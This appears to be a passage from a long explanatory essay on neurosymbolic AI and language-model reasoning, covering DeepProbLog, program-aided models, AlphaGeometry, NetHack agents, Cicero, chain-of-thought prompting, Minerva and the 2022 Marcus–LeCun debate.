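The network looks at one picture and gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. The logic program treats these as uncertain facts, such as "picture A shows a 3", and for this reason the network's part is called a neural predicate. A programmer supplies the rule: if A shows x and B shows y, the sum is x + y. To find the probability of a particular sum, the program goes through every pair of digits that gives it, multiplies the two probabilities in each pair and adds up the results. For a sum of 8,

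P(8) = Σ p_A(d) × p_B(8 − d), for d from 0 to 8

Suppose the network gives picture A a 0.6 chance of being a 3 and a 0.4 chance of being a 5, and gives picture B a 0.7 chance of being a 5 and a 0.3 chance of being a 3. There are two ways to get 8:

- 3 + 5, with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- 5 + 3, with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

The probability of 8 is therefore 0.54. The other possible sums are 6, with probability 0.18, and 10, with probability 0.28.

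Now suppose the correct sum is 8. Training adjusts the weights to make P(8) larger. A small increase in the probability that A is a 3 raises P(8) by 0.7 times as much, while the same increase for a 5 raises it by only 0.3 times as much. Because A's probabilities must add up to 1, training raises the probability of a 3 and lowers that of a 5. Over many pairs, the network learns to recognise digits even though nobody has labelled them individually.

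Manhaeve and colleagues compared this with an ordinary network that looks at both pictures and picks one of the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog was right about 97 per cent of the time and the ordinary network about 93 per cent. With 3,000 pairs the figures were about 92 and 78 per cent, so building in the rule for addition improved accuracy roughly as much as using ten times the data. A programmer can also add a rule for carrying, and the same digit reader then works for numbers of any length.

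The method has two weaknesses. First, the number of possible readings grows quickly, from 100 for two digits to 100 million for two four-digit numbers. Going through them all soon becomes impractical, so later systems use shortcuts or approximations. Second, a correct rule doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the right concepts. If every training pair were a 3 and a 4, the network could read each 3 as a 2 and each 4 as a 5 and still get 7 every time, but it would then add two 3s and get 4. Belle and Marcus acknowledge this problem, and also that a network may violate a rule that was part of its training.

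### Handing the calculation to a program

A simpler design leaves the network as it is and gives it tools. In May 2022, Ehud Karpas and colleagues at the Israeli company AI21 Labs described MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), a design in which a router picks a module to handle the user's question, such as a calculator, a currency converter, a database or the language model itself. AI21's version was called Jurassic-X. A company running such a system can update exchange rates without retraining the model.

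The calculator was there because language models were poor at arithmetic. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 multiplied two-digit numbers correctly only 29 per cent of the time. With a calculator, the network only has to extract the numbers and the operation from the question. It still has to learn to do this, and Karpas and colleagues spent much of their paper testing how well the skill carried over to longer numbers and new wordings.

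In November 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced Program-Aided Language Models (PAL), which replaced the fixed set of modules with a programming language. Asked how many screws are in a warehouse with 4,738 boxes of 6,291 screws each, the model writes a short program that names the two quantities and multiplies them. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 29,806,758. If the model translates the question incorrectly and writes a plus sign, the interpreter still computes the sum correctly, but the result, 11,029, is the wrong answer to the question.

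Gao and colleagues tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on computer code, on a set of school word problems called GSM8K. When Codex wrote out its steps in words and did the arithmetic itself, it solved about 66 per cent of the problems. With PAL, in which it wrote programs instead, it solved 72 per cent. The difference was much larger when the researchers replaced the numbers in the problems with bigger ones of up to seven digits. Accuracy with written steps fell below 25 per cent, while accuracy with PAL stayed above 60 per cent.

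These results suggest that Codex could often set up problems whose answers it could not calculate. In another test, when it had to work out the result of its own program without the interpreter, it solved only about 23 per cent of the original problems. Codex also relied on more than the formal structure of a program. On some tasks, replacing meaningful variable names with random letters made its programs considerably worse, although the names do not affect how the interpreter runs them.

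In 2023, Liangming Pan and colleagues extended the approach to logic puzzles with Logic-LM, in which a model translates the puzzle into formulas for a solver. They reported average gains of 39 per cent over ordinary prompting and 18 per cent over chain-of-thought prompting. The same year, Marcus and Davis tested language models with mathematical tools on science word problems and got mixed results. Belle and Marcus attribute the failures to missing common sense in the translation and to unreliable use of the tools. Both problems arise in the network, so a better solver would not fix them.

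### A network that draws and an engine that proves

In January 2024, Trieu Trinh and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published AlphaGeometry, a system that proves theorems in plane geometry. Many such proofs depend on adding a point or line that the problem does not mention. There are infinitely many candidates, and a conventional program has no good way to choose among them.

The task is to prove that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal too.

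1. A symbolic deduction engine applies its geometric rules and some algebra to the given facts until it finds nothing new. Here it does not reach the goal.
2. A language model, trained only on geometry, reads the problem and proposes a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine starts again with the new point. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

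For harder problems, the two parts alternate until the engine finds a proof or time runs out. A bad suggestion from the network wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because every deduction comes from the engine.

The engine also supplied the network's training data. It started from random figures, deduced what followed and worked backwards to find which points each proof needed. When a proof relied on a point that the theorem did not mention, that point gave the network an example of a useful construction. AlphaGeometry therefore fits more than one of Kautz's types.

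Trinh and colleagues tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 by itself | 0 |
| Deduction engine by itself | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry's developers estimated that an average gold medallist would have solved about 26 problems. The symbolic engine accounts for more than half of the problems AlphaGeometry solved, and the trained network accounts for the other eleven.

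This is probably the best evidence for hybrids among the three designs, since neither part comes close to the combined score. It is less clear how much of the result required a network. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues added an algebraic method from the 1970s to a similar deduction engine and solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop without a network. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved that year's Olympiad geometry problem in ordinary English, without a deduction engine. AlphaProof, a related system that pairs a network with the proof assistant Lean, is better grouped with the later AI proofs.

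### The NetHack competition

Marcus's favourite example in early 2022 was NetHack, a video game first released in 1987. The player goes down through some fifty levels of a dungeon to fetch an amulet and bring it back. The game generates a new dungeon each time, and a character who dies stays dead. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that pitted hand-written programs directly against trained networks.

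Symbolic programs took the top three places. The best one's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry, which is the "3 to 1" that Marcus cites in Nautilus. The neural entry was a hybrid, with a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else, including when to fight. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus put the gap between symbolic and neural agents at more than four to one. They trained networks on records of the winning program's play and improved considerably on earlier networks, but found that scaling alone did not close the gap.

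No entry came close to winning the game. The best program's median of 5,300 points was just above a beginner's score, while winning human games average almost seven million.

Marcus suspects that the networks lost because the dungeon is new in every game, so a player has to reason about objects and their relations and cannot interpolate between familiar positions. Hambro and colleagues give the more ordinary explanation that the programmers who wrote the symbolic bots knew the game and could code their strategies directly. The networks had to learn everything from rare rewards, and nobody knew a good way to give them the advice on the NetHack Wiki.

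Language models allow a partial test of these explanations, because they are trained on text about NetHack before they play. At first this helped very little. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* scores progress from 0 per cent at the start to 100 per cent for a win, and OpenAI's o1-preview led its early results with an average of 1.57 per cent. By 2026, the best published game on this scale, played by GPT-6 Astra, had reached 20.6 per cent, according to *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *PRO-LONG* gave GPT-5.6 coding tools and a complete log of its play, which it could search by writing programs. Its best first game reached 25.7 per cent, and its best result when it could keep the log across five consecutive games was 40.8 per cent.

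*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026. Kenny had spent months building software to connect language models to the game and expected careful hand-crafting to be the way to win. Instead, Astra wrote its own connecting software, including helper programs for routine tasks and files that served as its memory, and won on its third attempt. It could consult reference material, including the game's source code.

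A general-purpose network has thus won in a dungeon it had never seen, which no entry managed in 2021. This is hard to reconcile with Marcus's explanation, at least for current models. The win doesn't show that symbols are useless, because the network relied on programs, but it wrote those programs itself, whereas people wrote the 2021 winners. One win is also weak evidence of reliability. Astra played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, while the competition made entrants play every kind of character. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, dismiss earlier wins by bots and AI models as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and easy characters. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company, and report that its search system finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80 per cent of dungeons. Searching for a path is a different task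 from playing a single life, but the result is another success for search guided by programs.

### Cicero

In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Players have to persuade others as well as plan. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once.

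Cicero used separate components for planning and for writing messages. A planning module predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, and searched for good moves in response. It then passed its intended moves to a language model, which wrote messages to fit them. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much.

Marcus and Davis saw this as a success for hybrids. They were impressed by how much structure Meta's researchers had built in, and suggested that machine learning might be most valuable inside such structured systems. They also doubted that the design would transfer easily to anything else. Others took this last point as the main lesson and saw Cicero as a detour that had occupied a large team and produced a machine that could only play one game.

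Later work partly supports each side. In 2024, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play two dozen games with Cicero and found that it won mostly through strategy and negotiated less well than the human players. This suggests that the planner contributed more to Cicero's success than the language model did. In 2025, Alexander Duffy and colleagues released software that lets ordinary language models play whole games of Diplomacy without special training. A system therefore no longer has to be purpose-built to take part in the game, but these models mostly played one another, so their games do not show that they could match Cicero against good human players.

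### The objections to building in knowledge

The oldest objection to symbolic systems is the labour they require. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense as logical rules, and decades later his staff were still adding to its millions of entries. Even for a game, the symbolic NetHack programs often ran to thousands of lines. The winner's instructions just for eating covered fresh corpses, stored rations and praying when about to faint from hunger, unless it had prayed in the last 500 turns.

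Hand-written rules are also brittle, because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation. Some competitors kept weak characters on the upper levels, away from dangerous monsters. Hambro and colleagues think this precaution contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a character that does not explore runs out of food.

In their 2020 paper on a "third wave" of AI, Garcez and Lamb reply that people need not write all the rules. The network should learn from data first, and researchers can then extract symbols by querying it. Garcez adds that data can correct wrong rules, which should make the system less brittle. He proposes that the system learn a little, reason a little and repeat. However, he calls extraction the main bottleneck and says it is daunting, "if not impossible", for networks the size of a language model. He hopes to avoid this problem by extracting rules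 from small parts of a network while it is still learning. His examples include medical images, towers of blocks and handwritten digits, so the approach remains largely a research programme.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training systems through rewards), made a more general objection in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it outperform these programs by a large margin. He cites chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples.

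NetHack fits this pattern well. So do AlphaGeometry's results, where hand-written heuristics added four problems to the engine's score and a trained network added eleven. But Sutton's general methods include search as well as learning, and a chess program's search manipulates symbols. His argument is therefore more against hand-written strategies than against symbols. AlphaGeometry's engine contains the rules of geometry but very little guidance on how to use them.

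Defenders of hybrids reject the stronger claim that scale is all one needs. In December 2025, d'Avila Garcez said that scaling had failed because language models still make things up and have not become general intelligence. The first complaint is fair, but falling short of general intelligence doesn't show that progress has stopped, and Astra's win came nine months later. Belle and Marcus call the neurosymbolic approach likely necessary but "not sufficient on its own". They argue that logical reasoning must still work when names and symbols change, that language models often fail when this happens, and that a separate logical solver is therefore unavoidable. But the failures of some models don't show that no network could learn to reason this way.

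Their better argument is that solvers offer guarantees. However large a network is, a high test score does not prove that it will never break a rule, whereas a sound solver is guaranteed not to break one on any problem stated correctly in its language. That makes a solver valuable for checking a chip design or a geometry proof, but it helps much less with summarising a letter, because nobody can write down exactly what a correct summary is.

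## What did step-by-step prompting achieve in 2022?

At the end of 2021, people who doubted that scale was enough could cite evidence from DeepMind, which was itself building ever larger language models. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six models, ranging from 44 million weights to 280 billion in the largest, Gopher. All six trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text, so they differed mainly in size and in the computing power used to train them.

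Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models on 152 tasks. Gopher did better on about 90 per cent of them, and by more than a quarter on half of them. The gains were largest in subjects such as medicine and the humanities, and smaller in mathematics, logic and common sense. On some tests, including abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, Gopher did worse than a smaller model. The researchers concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring a breakthrough on some kinds of mathematical and logical problems.

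The testing method probably contributed to this result. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice, and Gopher answered by giving a probability to each option, so it never wrote out the working that most people would need to do abstract algebra.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

People usually gave a language model a new kind of problem by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by the question. The model's weights stayed the same, and it simply continued the text. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an ordinary prompt that asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, and gives the answer, 11. The prompt then asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 instead of 9.

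The chain-of-thought prompt differed only in its solved example, whose answer now explained that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model answered the apple question in the same style. It wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, which was the correct answer.

Writing the steps can help because a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If the model has to answer at once, it must fit the subtraction and the addition into one pass. If it writes the 3 first, the 3 becomes part of its input, and only the addition remains. The model also writes more text for a problem with more steps, and so does more computation.

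Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples and used them to test several families of models on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Wei and colleagues give these results, in per cent of problems solved:

| Model | Weights | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
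| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

LaMDA and PaLM were Google's models. The small models did slightly worse with the new prompt because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense, but the largest improved greatly. PaLM narrowly beat the previous record of 55 per cent, which OpenAI had set by training GPT-3 on thousands of these problems and adding a second network to score its solutions.

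The table also changes how Gopher's results should be interpreted. Making PaLM nearly seventy times larger raised its score by 13 points with ordinary prompts, but by 53 with worked examples. This does not contradict Rae and colleagues, who had written only about scale alone, but it does show that a model's score under one kind of prompt is a poor guide to what the model can do.

Most of the gains came on problems with several steps. GPT-3's score fell slightly on problems that take a single operation, from 91 to 89 per cent, but rose from 34 to 92 per cent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems. Making a model larger also seems to have improved how it interpreted questions. When asked how many 6-inch pieces one can cut from 4 feet of wire, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM multiplied 4 by 6, while the 540-billion-parameter version converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and divided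 by 6.

PaLM's score on GSM8K rose only from 56.9 to 58.6 per cent when Wei and colleagues had a program redo the arithmetic in its steps. Most of its remaining errors must therefore have come from choosing the wrong calculation. But the numbers in GSM8K are small, and the later PAL experiments showed that exact computation helps much more with large ones.

### Why did the worked examples help?

Wei and colleagues tested three simpler explanations on LaMDA and PaLM. On GSM8K, the largest LaMDA solved 6.5 per cent of the problems with an ordinary prompt and 14.3 per cent with chains of thought.

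One test checked whether the model only needed to write down the right equation. When the examples showed an equation and no words, LaMDA solved 5.4 per cent of the problems. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25 per cent more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking 25 per cent of the minutes instead of the points and also getting the sum wrong. When the examples included words, it found that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and 9 in total. Equations alone helped on easier sets of problems, where one can read the equation more or less directly from the question.

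Another possible explanation for the gain was the extra computation. To test this, the researchers had the model write a row of dots, as long as the equation would have been, before its answer. The model solved 6.4 per cent of the problems. This is evidence that extra tokens do not help by themselves, but it is limited because nothing in the model's training had taught it to use dots for calculating.

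Finally, the examples might have helped by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. If so, they should also help when the explanation comes after the answer, but LaMDA solved only 6.1 per cent of the problems that way. The steps apparently have to come first, which is some evidence that the answer depends on them. Later researchers tested this more directly by altering the steps.

The exact wording of the examples had a fairly small effect on accuracy in arithmetic. Examples by two other members of the team gave 15.5 and 17.6 per cent, and solutions by paid workers with no background in machine learning gave about 13. Wording mattered more on some other tasks. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone, accuracy ranged from 71 to over 99 per cent depending on who wrote the examples. Two members of the team could not write a prompt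 that got models to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

Wei and colleagues also read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found that at least 48 were logically sound. Of 50 wrong solutions, 23 were nearly right, with a slip in arithmetic or a missing step, and the rest misunderstood the problem or were incoherent. The researchers warn that a correct answer is a less reliable sign of sound reasoning on multiple-choice questions, because a model can easily reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

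### Longer problems than the examples

One of their tests addressed the old complaint that networks fail on longer inputs. The model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Every example in the prompt used a two-word name. With written steps, the largest PaLM got about 99 per cent of two-word names right, 95 per cent of three-word names and 63 per cent of four-word names. Without them, it got 8 per cent of two-word names right and failed on longer names.

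This is much better than Lake and Baroni's networks did on long SCAN commands, but it still falls short of a rule that works at any length. If every word carried the same risk of error, 99 per cent accuracy on two words would imply about 98 per cent on four. Accuracy actually fell much further, so the longer names must have caused some difficulty besides giving the model more chances to make a mistake.

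### Who found it first?

The idea had several earlier versions. In 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model was more likely to get a sum right if a character in the story explained it step by step. In 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published a prompt for solving a problem "by splitting it into steps", but did not measure how well it worked.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad", which greatly improved the models' performance on long addition and on predicting what a computer program would do. Both tasks have a fixed procedure that a model can follow line by line in the scratchpad. Wei and colleagues showed that the intermediate steps could be ordinary sentences, that the method worked across many subjects, and that a large model needed only a handful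 of examples and no further training.

### "Let's think step by step"

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima, Gu and colleagues (May 2022), introduced a two-stage method that doesn't use the examples. Suppose the question is how many punches a boxer throws in five three-minute rounds, at 25 punches a minute.

1. A program adds "Let's think step by step" after the question. The model writes that the boxer throws 75 punches in three minutes and 375 in five rounds.
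2. The program gives the question and this working back to the model, followed by the start of a sentence that announces the answer. The model completes it with 375.

With a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, this one general sentence raised accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K. Eight examples with worked steps raised it further, to 93.0 and 48.7 per cent. Eight examples with answers but no steps helped less than the single sentence, reaching only 33.8 and 15.6 per cent.

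Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen wordings on MultiArith. These are some of the results:

| Words after the question | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| None | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

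The word "First," contains no instruction to reason, yet it worked almost as well as the best sentence, probably because the text after it is likely to be a list of steps. The useful wordings seem to have steered the model towards the kind of text in which people work things out. That would explain why the method needs no examples, but it also suggests that the model learned to work things out from the many worked solutions in its training text.

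The sentence made little difference on arithmetic problems with only one or two steps, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy fell from 69 to 65 per cent. The model sometimes chose more than one option. When asked what people need to get in shape, it recommended exercise, a healthy diet and sleep, and then chose three of the five answers. In arithmetic, it sometimes reached the right answer but then added more steps and ended with a wrong one.

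A few of the gains depended on how the researchers collected the answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy appeared to rise from 13 to 55 per cent. Guessing would score about 50, so the low starting score must reflect answers in the wrong format. When Kojima and colleagues used a plainer phrase to ask for the answer, accuracy was 54 per cent without step-by-step prompting and 52 per cent with it. The improvements on MultiArith and GSM8K were real, since they hardly changed under the plainer phrase.

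### Taking a vote

A model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities can write a different solution each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this to improve on a single chain of thought. They had the model answer each question 40 times and took the most common final answer. If aᵢ is the answer from attempt i, the method chooses the answer a that maximises

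Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where each term is 1 if attempt i gave the answer a and 0 if it did not. The steps in each attempt do not count in the vote.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 40 per cent of its attempts, and no single wrong answer turns up in more than 10 per cent. One attempt will probably fail. But in 40 attempts, the right answer should appear about 16 times and the most common wrong one about 4 times, so a vote among them will almost certainly pick the right answer. Voting lowers accuracy if a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

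The vote raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent, and LaMDA's from 17.1 to 27.7. UL2, a model with 20 billion weights, improved only from 4.1 to 7.3. PaLM's large gain means that there were many problems it could solve, but not reliably. This is evidence that the models have the ability to solve such problems, but also that one cannot depend on it.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to solutions with higher probabilities under the model. Once they adjusted the probabilities for length, this gave almost the same result as counting every vote equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. The probability of a text was evidently a poor measure of how sound its argument was.

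### Minerva and the forecasters

GSM8K's problems are at the level of a good primary school, and those in MATH are much harder. According to *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), MATH contains 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A group that included the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt released it in 2021, when the best published score was 6.9 per cent.

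Steinhardt then organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years. He reports in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that they expected 12.7 per cent on MATH by June 2022 and more than 50 per cent by 2025. He found the 2025 figure surprisingly high at the time. On 30 June 2022, Google announced a score of 50.3 per cent on MATH.

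*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on 38.5 billion tokens, mostly from scientific papers and web pages with mathematical formulas. Minerva wrote its solutions step by step, without a calculator or other tools. PaLM had scored 8.8 per cent on the MATH benchmark. Minerva scored 33.6 per cent with one attempt per problem, and 50.3 per cent when the most common answer among 64 attempts was used. The extra training therefore added about 25 percentage points, and choosing the most common answer added about 17 more.

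Forecasters had considered such a result very unlikely. Steinhardt also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, to predict the score for 2026, and even for that year the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 per cent. The contest's website restricted how much uncertainty forecasters could express, but one of them, Eli Lifland, thought the result would very likely have been outside his expected range anyway. Progress was slower than expected on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. The forecasts show that informed people badly underestimated the method, but they don't show how Minerva arrived at its answers.

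Lewkowycz and colleagues looked into that separately, mostly with a smaller version of Minerva. A program had marked only the final answers, so they read a sample of solutions by hand. They estimated that about 8 per cent of the correct answers came from incomplete or faulty reasoning, rising to 30 per cent at the hardest level. To check for memorisation, they searched the mathematical web pages the model was trained on for 100 problems it answered especially consistently, and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in twenty problems and found no clear drop in accuracy. Twenty is a small sample, however, and similar problems in the training data could still have helped the model.

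Minerva did worse at arithmetic as the numbers got longer, just as PaLM did worse with longer names. It got more than 80 per cent of ten-digit additions right but only a little over 20 per cent of eighteen-digit ones. A calculator would have prevented these errors, and Lewkowycz and colleagues list the lack of one among Minerva's limitations. They expected the best systems to combine written reasoning with programs and formal proof.

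Models have since surpassed these scores. By mid-2024, leading models solved about 96 per cent of GSM8K. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the best MATH score by 2025, which turned out to be 94.8 per cent. Researchers still use MATH to study small models, as in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, but it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another. Several AI systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, according to *Hurtling Through 2026*.

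### Logic in invented worlds

A word problem may resemble thousands of others on the internet, so a model that answers it correctly could be either reasoning or matching patterns. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, October 2022) introduced a test that avoids this ambiguity. A program generates a small world of categories, writes out its rules in English and adds a statement for the model to judge true or false. Some of the worlds agree with real life and others contradict it. A third kind uses made-up names for the categories, so the model cannot have read anything about them. Every question can be answered by applying a single rule of inference several times, the same rule as in the example of Gilfred and the squirgles.

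Saparov and He assessed the model's steps rather than relying on its final answer, since a model that guesses between "true" and "false" is right half the time. The sentences are simple enough for a program to translate each step back into logic and check whether it follows from what came before, whether the model has skipped anything, and whether the step leads towards the goal.

In one example, Fae is a cat, all cats are carnivores, and no carnivore is herbivorous. Carnivores are also mammals, and mammals are vertebrates. The task is to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. A model may correctly infer that Fae is a carnivore and then that Fae is a mammal. The second inference is valid but doesn't help answer the question, and the model can go on to prove that Fae is a vertebrate and an animal without ever answering it.

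Saparov and He tested several versions of GPT-3 and found this weakness. The larger models were good at single steps, even with invented categories, but when several valid steps were available, they sometimes took the wrong one and failed to complete the proof. They made this mistake much less often in worlds that matched real life, which suggests that they were using real-world knowledge, such as facts about cats, to choose the next step. The problem persisted with voting and with examples that showed how to search through the possibilities in order.

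The valid steps matter most for Marcus's argument about variables. A system that applies the rule to a category that is new to it is doing what variable binding is supposed to make possible, whatever the mechanism. The poor choices are a failure of search, which conventional programs do very well. In worlds this small, a program could derive every consequence and look for the answer among them. AlphaGeometry later left the choice of constructions to its network, but its designers had trained the network specifically to choose them.

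### What the researchers claimed

Saparov and He concluded that the models were "generally capable of reasoning", except when planning a proof. Kojima and colleagues called them "decent zero-shot reasoners". They argued that memorisation was unlikely because a single sentence had improved several models on very different tasks. This is a good argument that the models had not stored the answers, but a weaker one that they had not learned general patterns for writing out solutions, because such patterns would also carry over from task to task. Kojima and colleagues acknowledged that the companies had published too little about their training data to settle the matter.

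Wei and colleagues were more cautious. They left open whether the network was reasoning and pointed out that the steps it writes may be wrong.

The models of 2022 did reason by the problem-solving standard, though unreliably, and they did so without a calculator or a logic engine. It is less clear whether they reasoned without symbols, because a written "23 − 20 = 3" is a string of symbols that the model reads before taking the next step. Rothschild can cite this to support his view that natural language supplies the symbolic system. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires symbols can also accept these results, since the models did best when they could write symbols down.

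## How did each side read the results of 2022?

The researchers who tested step-by-step prompting wrote fairly little about what their results meant for the old dispute. Magazine writers and bloggers took up that question between March and August 2022, while also arguing about image generators, model size and how soon AI would match human intelligence.

### Was scaling running out?

Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in Nautilus on 10 March. The text is more guarded than the title, which suggests that progress had stopped. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits", because models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He added that the scaling laws OpenAI had published in 2020 describe how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and that they are only observed trends,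 which could end.

His evidence about reasoning came from DeepMind's study of Gopher. Wei and colleagues had already posted their first chain-of-thought results in January. Those results suggest that scaling had brought limited gains in reasoning partly because of how researchers prompted the models.

Marcus gave four reasons for preferring hybrids. Much of the world's knowledge is already in symbolic form, and networks struggled even with arithmetic. Symbols are better suited to several kinds of computing, such as representing how parts make up a whole or searching a large database. Networks are also black boxes, and symbols might make them easier to understand. The experiments of 2022 support the point about arithmetic, since Codex did much better on large numbers when a program did the calculation. But all four are reasons a hybrid would be more useful or easier to trust, and a network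 with all these faults could still reason.

### A wall or a hurdle?

Jacob Browning, a philosopher at New York University, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Marcus in the magazine *Noema* in June. *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* lists earlier obstacles that critics had thought neural networks could not overcome. The networks of the 1960s could not compute some simple functions, and backpropagation solved that in the 1980s. Later networks were hard to train, then lacked data and computing power, and then needed too many hand-labelled examples. Researchers got past each of these obstacles, and the essay calls symbolic reasoning "today's seemingly insurmountable wall".

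Browning and LeCun agree with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. But they think a network can learn to do this from examples of people using symbols, so engineers don't have to build the ability in. They also think a system can have part of this ability. For example, DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI had just released, could draw a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher in a tropical shirt. Asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. Browning and LeCun expect such a system to improve, and they say Marcus thinks it has none of the ability and never will.

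They trace this difference to a dispute in psychology. If people are born able to manipulate symbols, then words and numerals are products of that inner ability. If people invented symbols in order to cooperate, then each child first learns to use them in public and only later to reason silently. Chain-of-thought prompting seems closer to the second account, since the models did best when they could write out their steps. But it is weak evidence about how children come to reason, because language models learn from text by people who already could.

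Browning and LeCun also objected to adding a symbolic module on technical grounds. Training adjusts weights in small steps, which works only if a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output. A module that applies strict rules to discrete symbols does not meet this condition, so the network cannot learn through it. The objection applies to some hybrids, but DeepProbLog had already avoided the problem in 2018 by having its logic program work with probabilities.

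Browning and LeCun's historical argument is weaker than it looks. The obstacles that researchers have already overcome are not evidence about the next one unless all of them had something in common, such as being solvable with more data and computing power. But Browning and LeCun wrote that nobody could build human-like intelligence just by scaling up.

### "A learned hybrid is still a hybrid"

Marcus replied in the same magazine in August with *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, complaining that Browning and LeCun had misdescribed him. He wrote that he had called deep learning by itself the wrong tool for certain jobs, including reasoning, but had never said it could make no further progress. He also said he had considered in 2001 whether a system could learn to manipulate symbols, and had thought it unlikely but had not ruled it out.

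He also separated the question of how a system comes to have an ability from the question of how it works once it has it. A network that learned to manipulate symbols would combine a network with symbol manipulation, and "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He then divided systems into three kinds:

1. Systems with symbol manipulation built in from the start, such as almost any programming language.
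2. Systems that start without it but can acquire it, given the right data and training.
3. Systems that cannot fully acquire it even with adequate training.

Marcus put the deep learning systems of 2022 in the third group, with some caveats. His evidence was that they had not reliably learned operations such as multiplication despite enormous amounts of data. But a network that fails to learn something under one kind of training could belong to either the second group or the third. Lake and Baroni's work shows how hard it is to tell which. Their 2023 network overcame the "jump twice" failure through a change in training.

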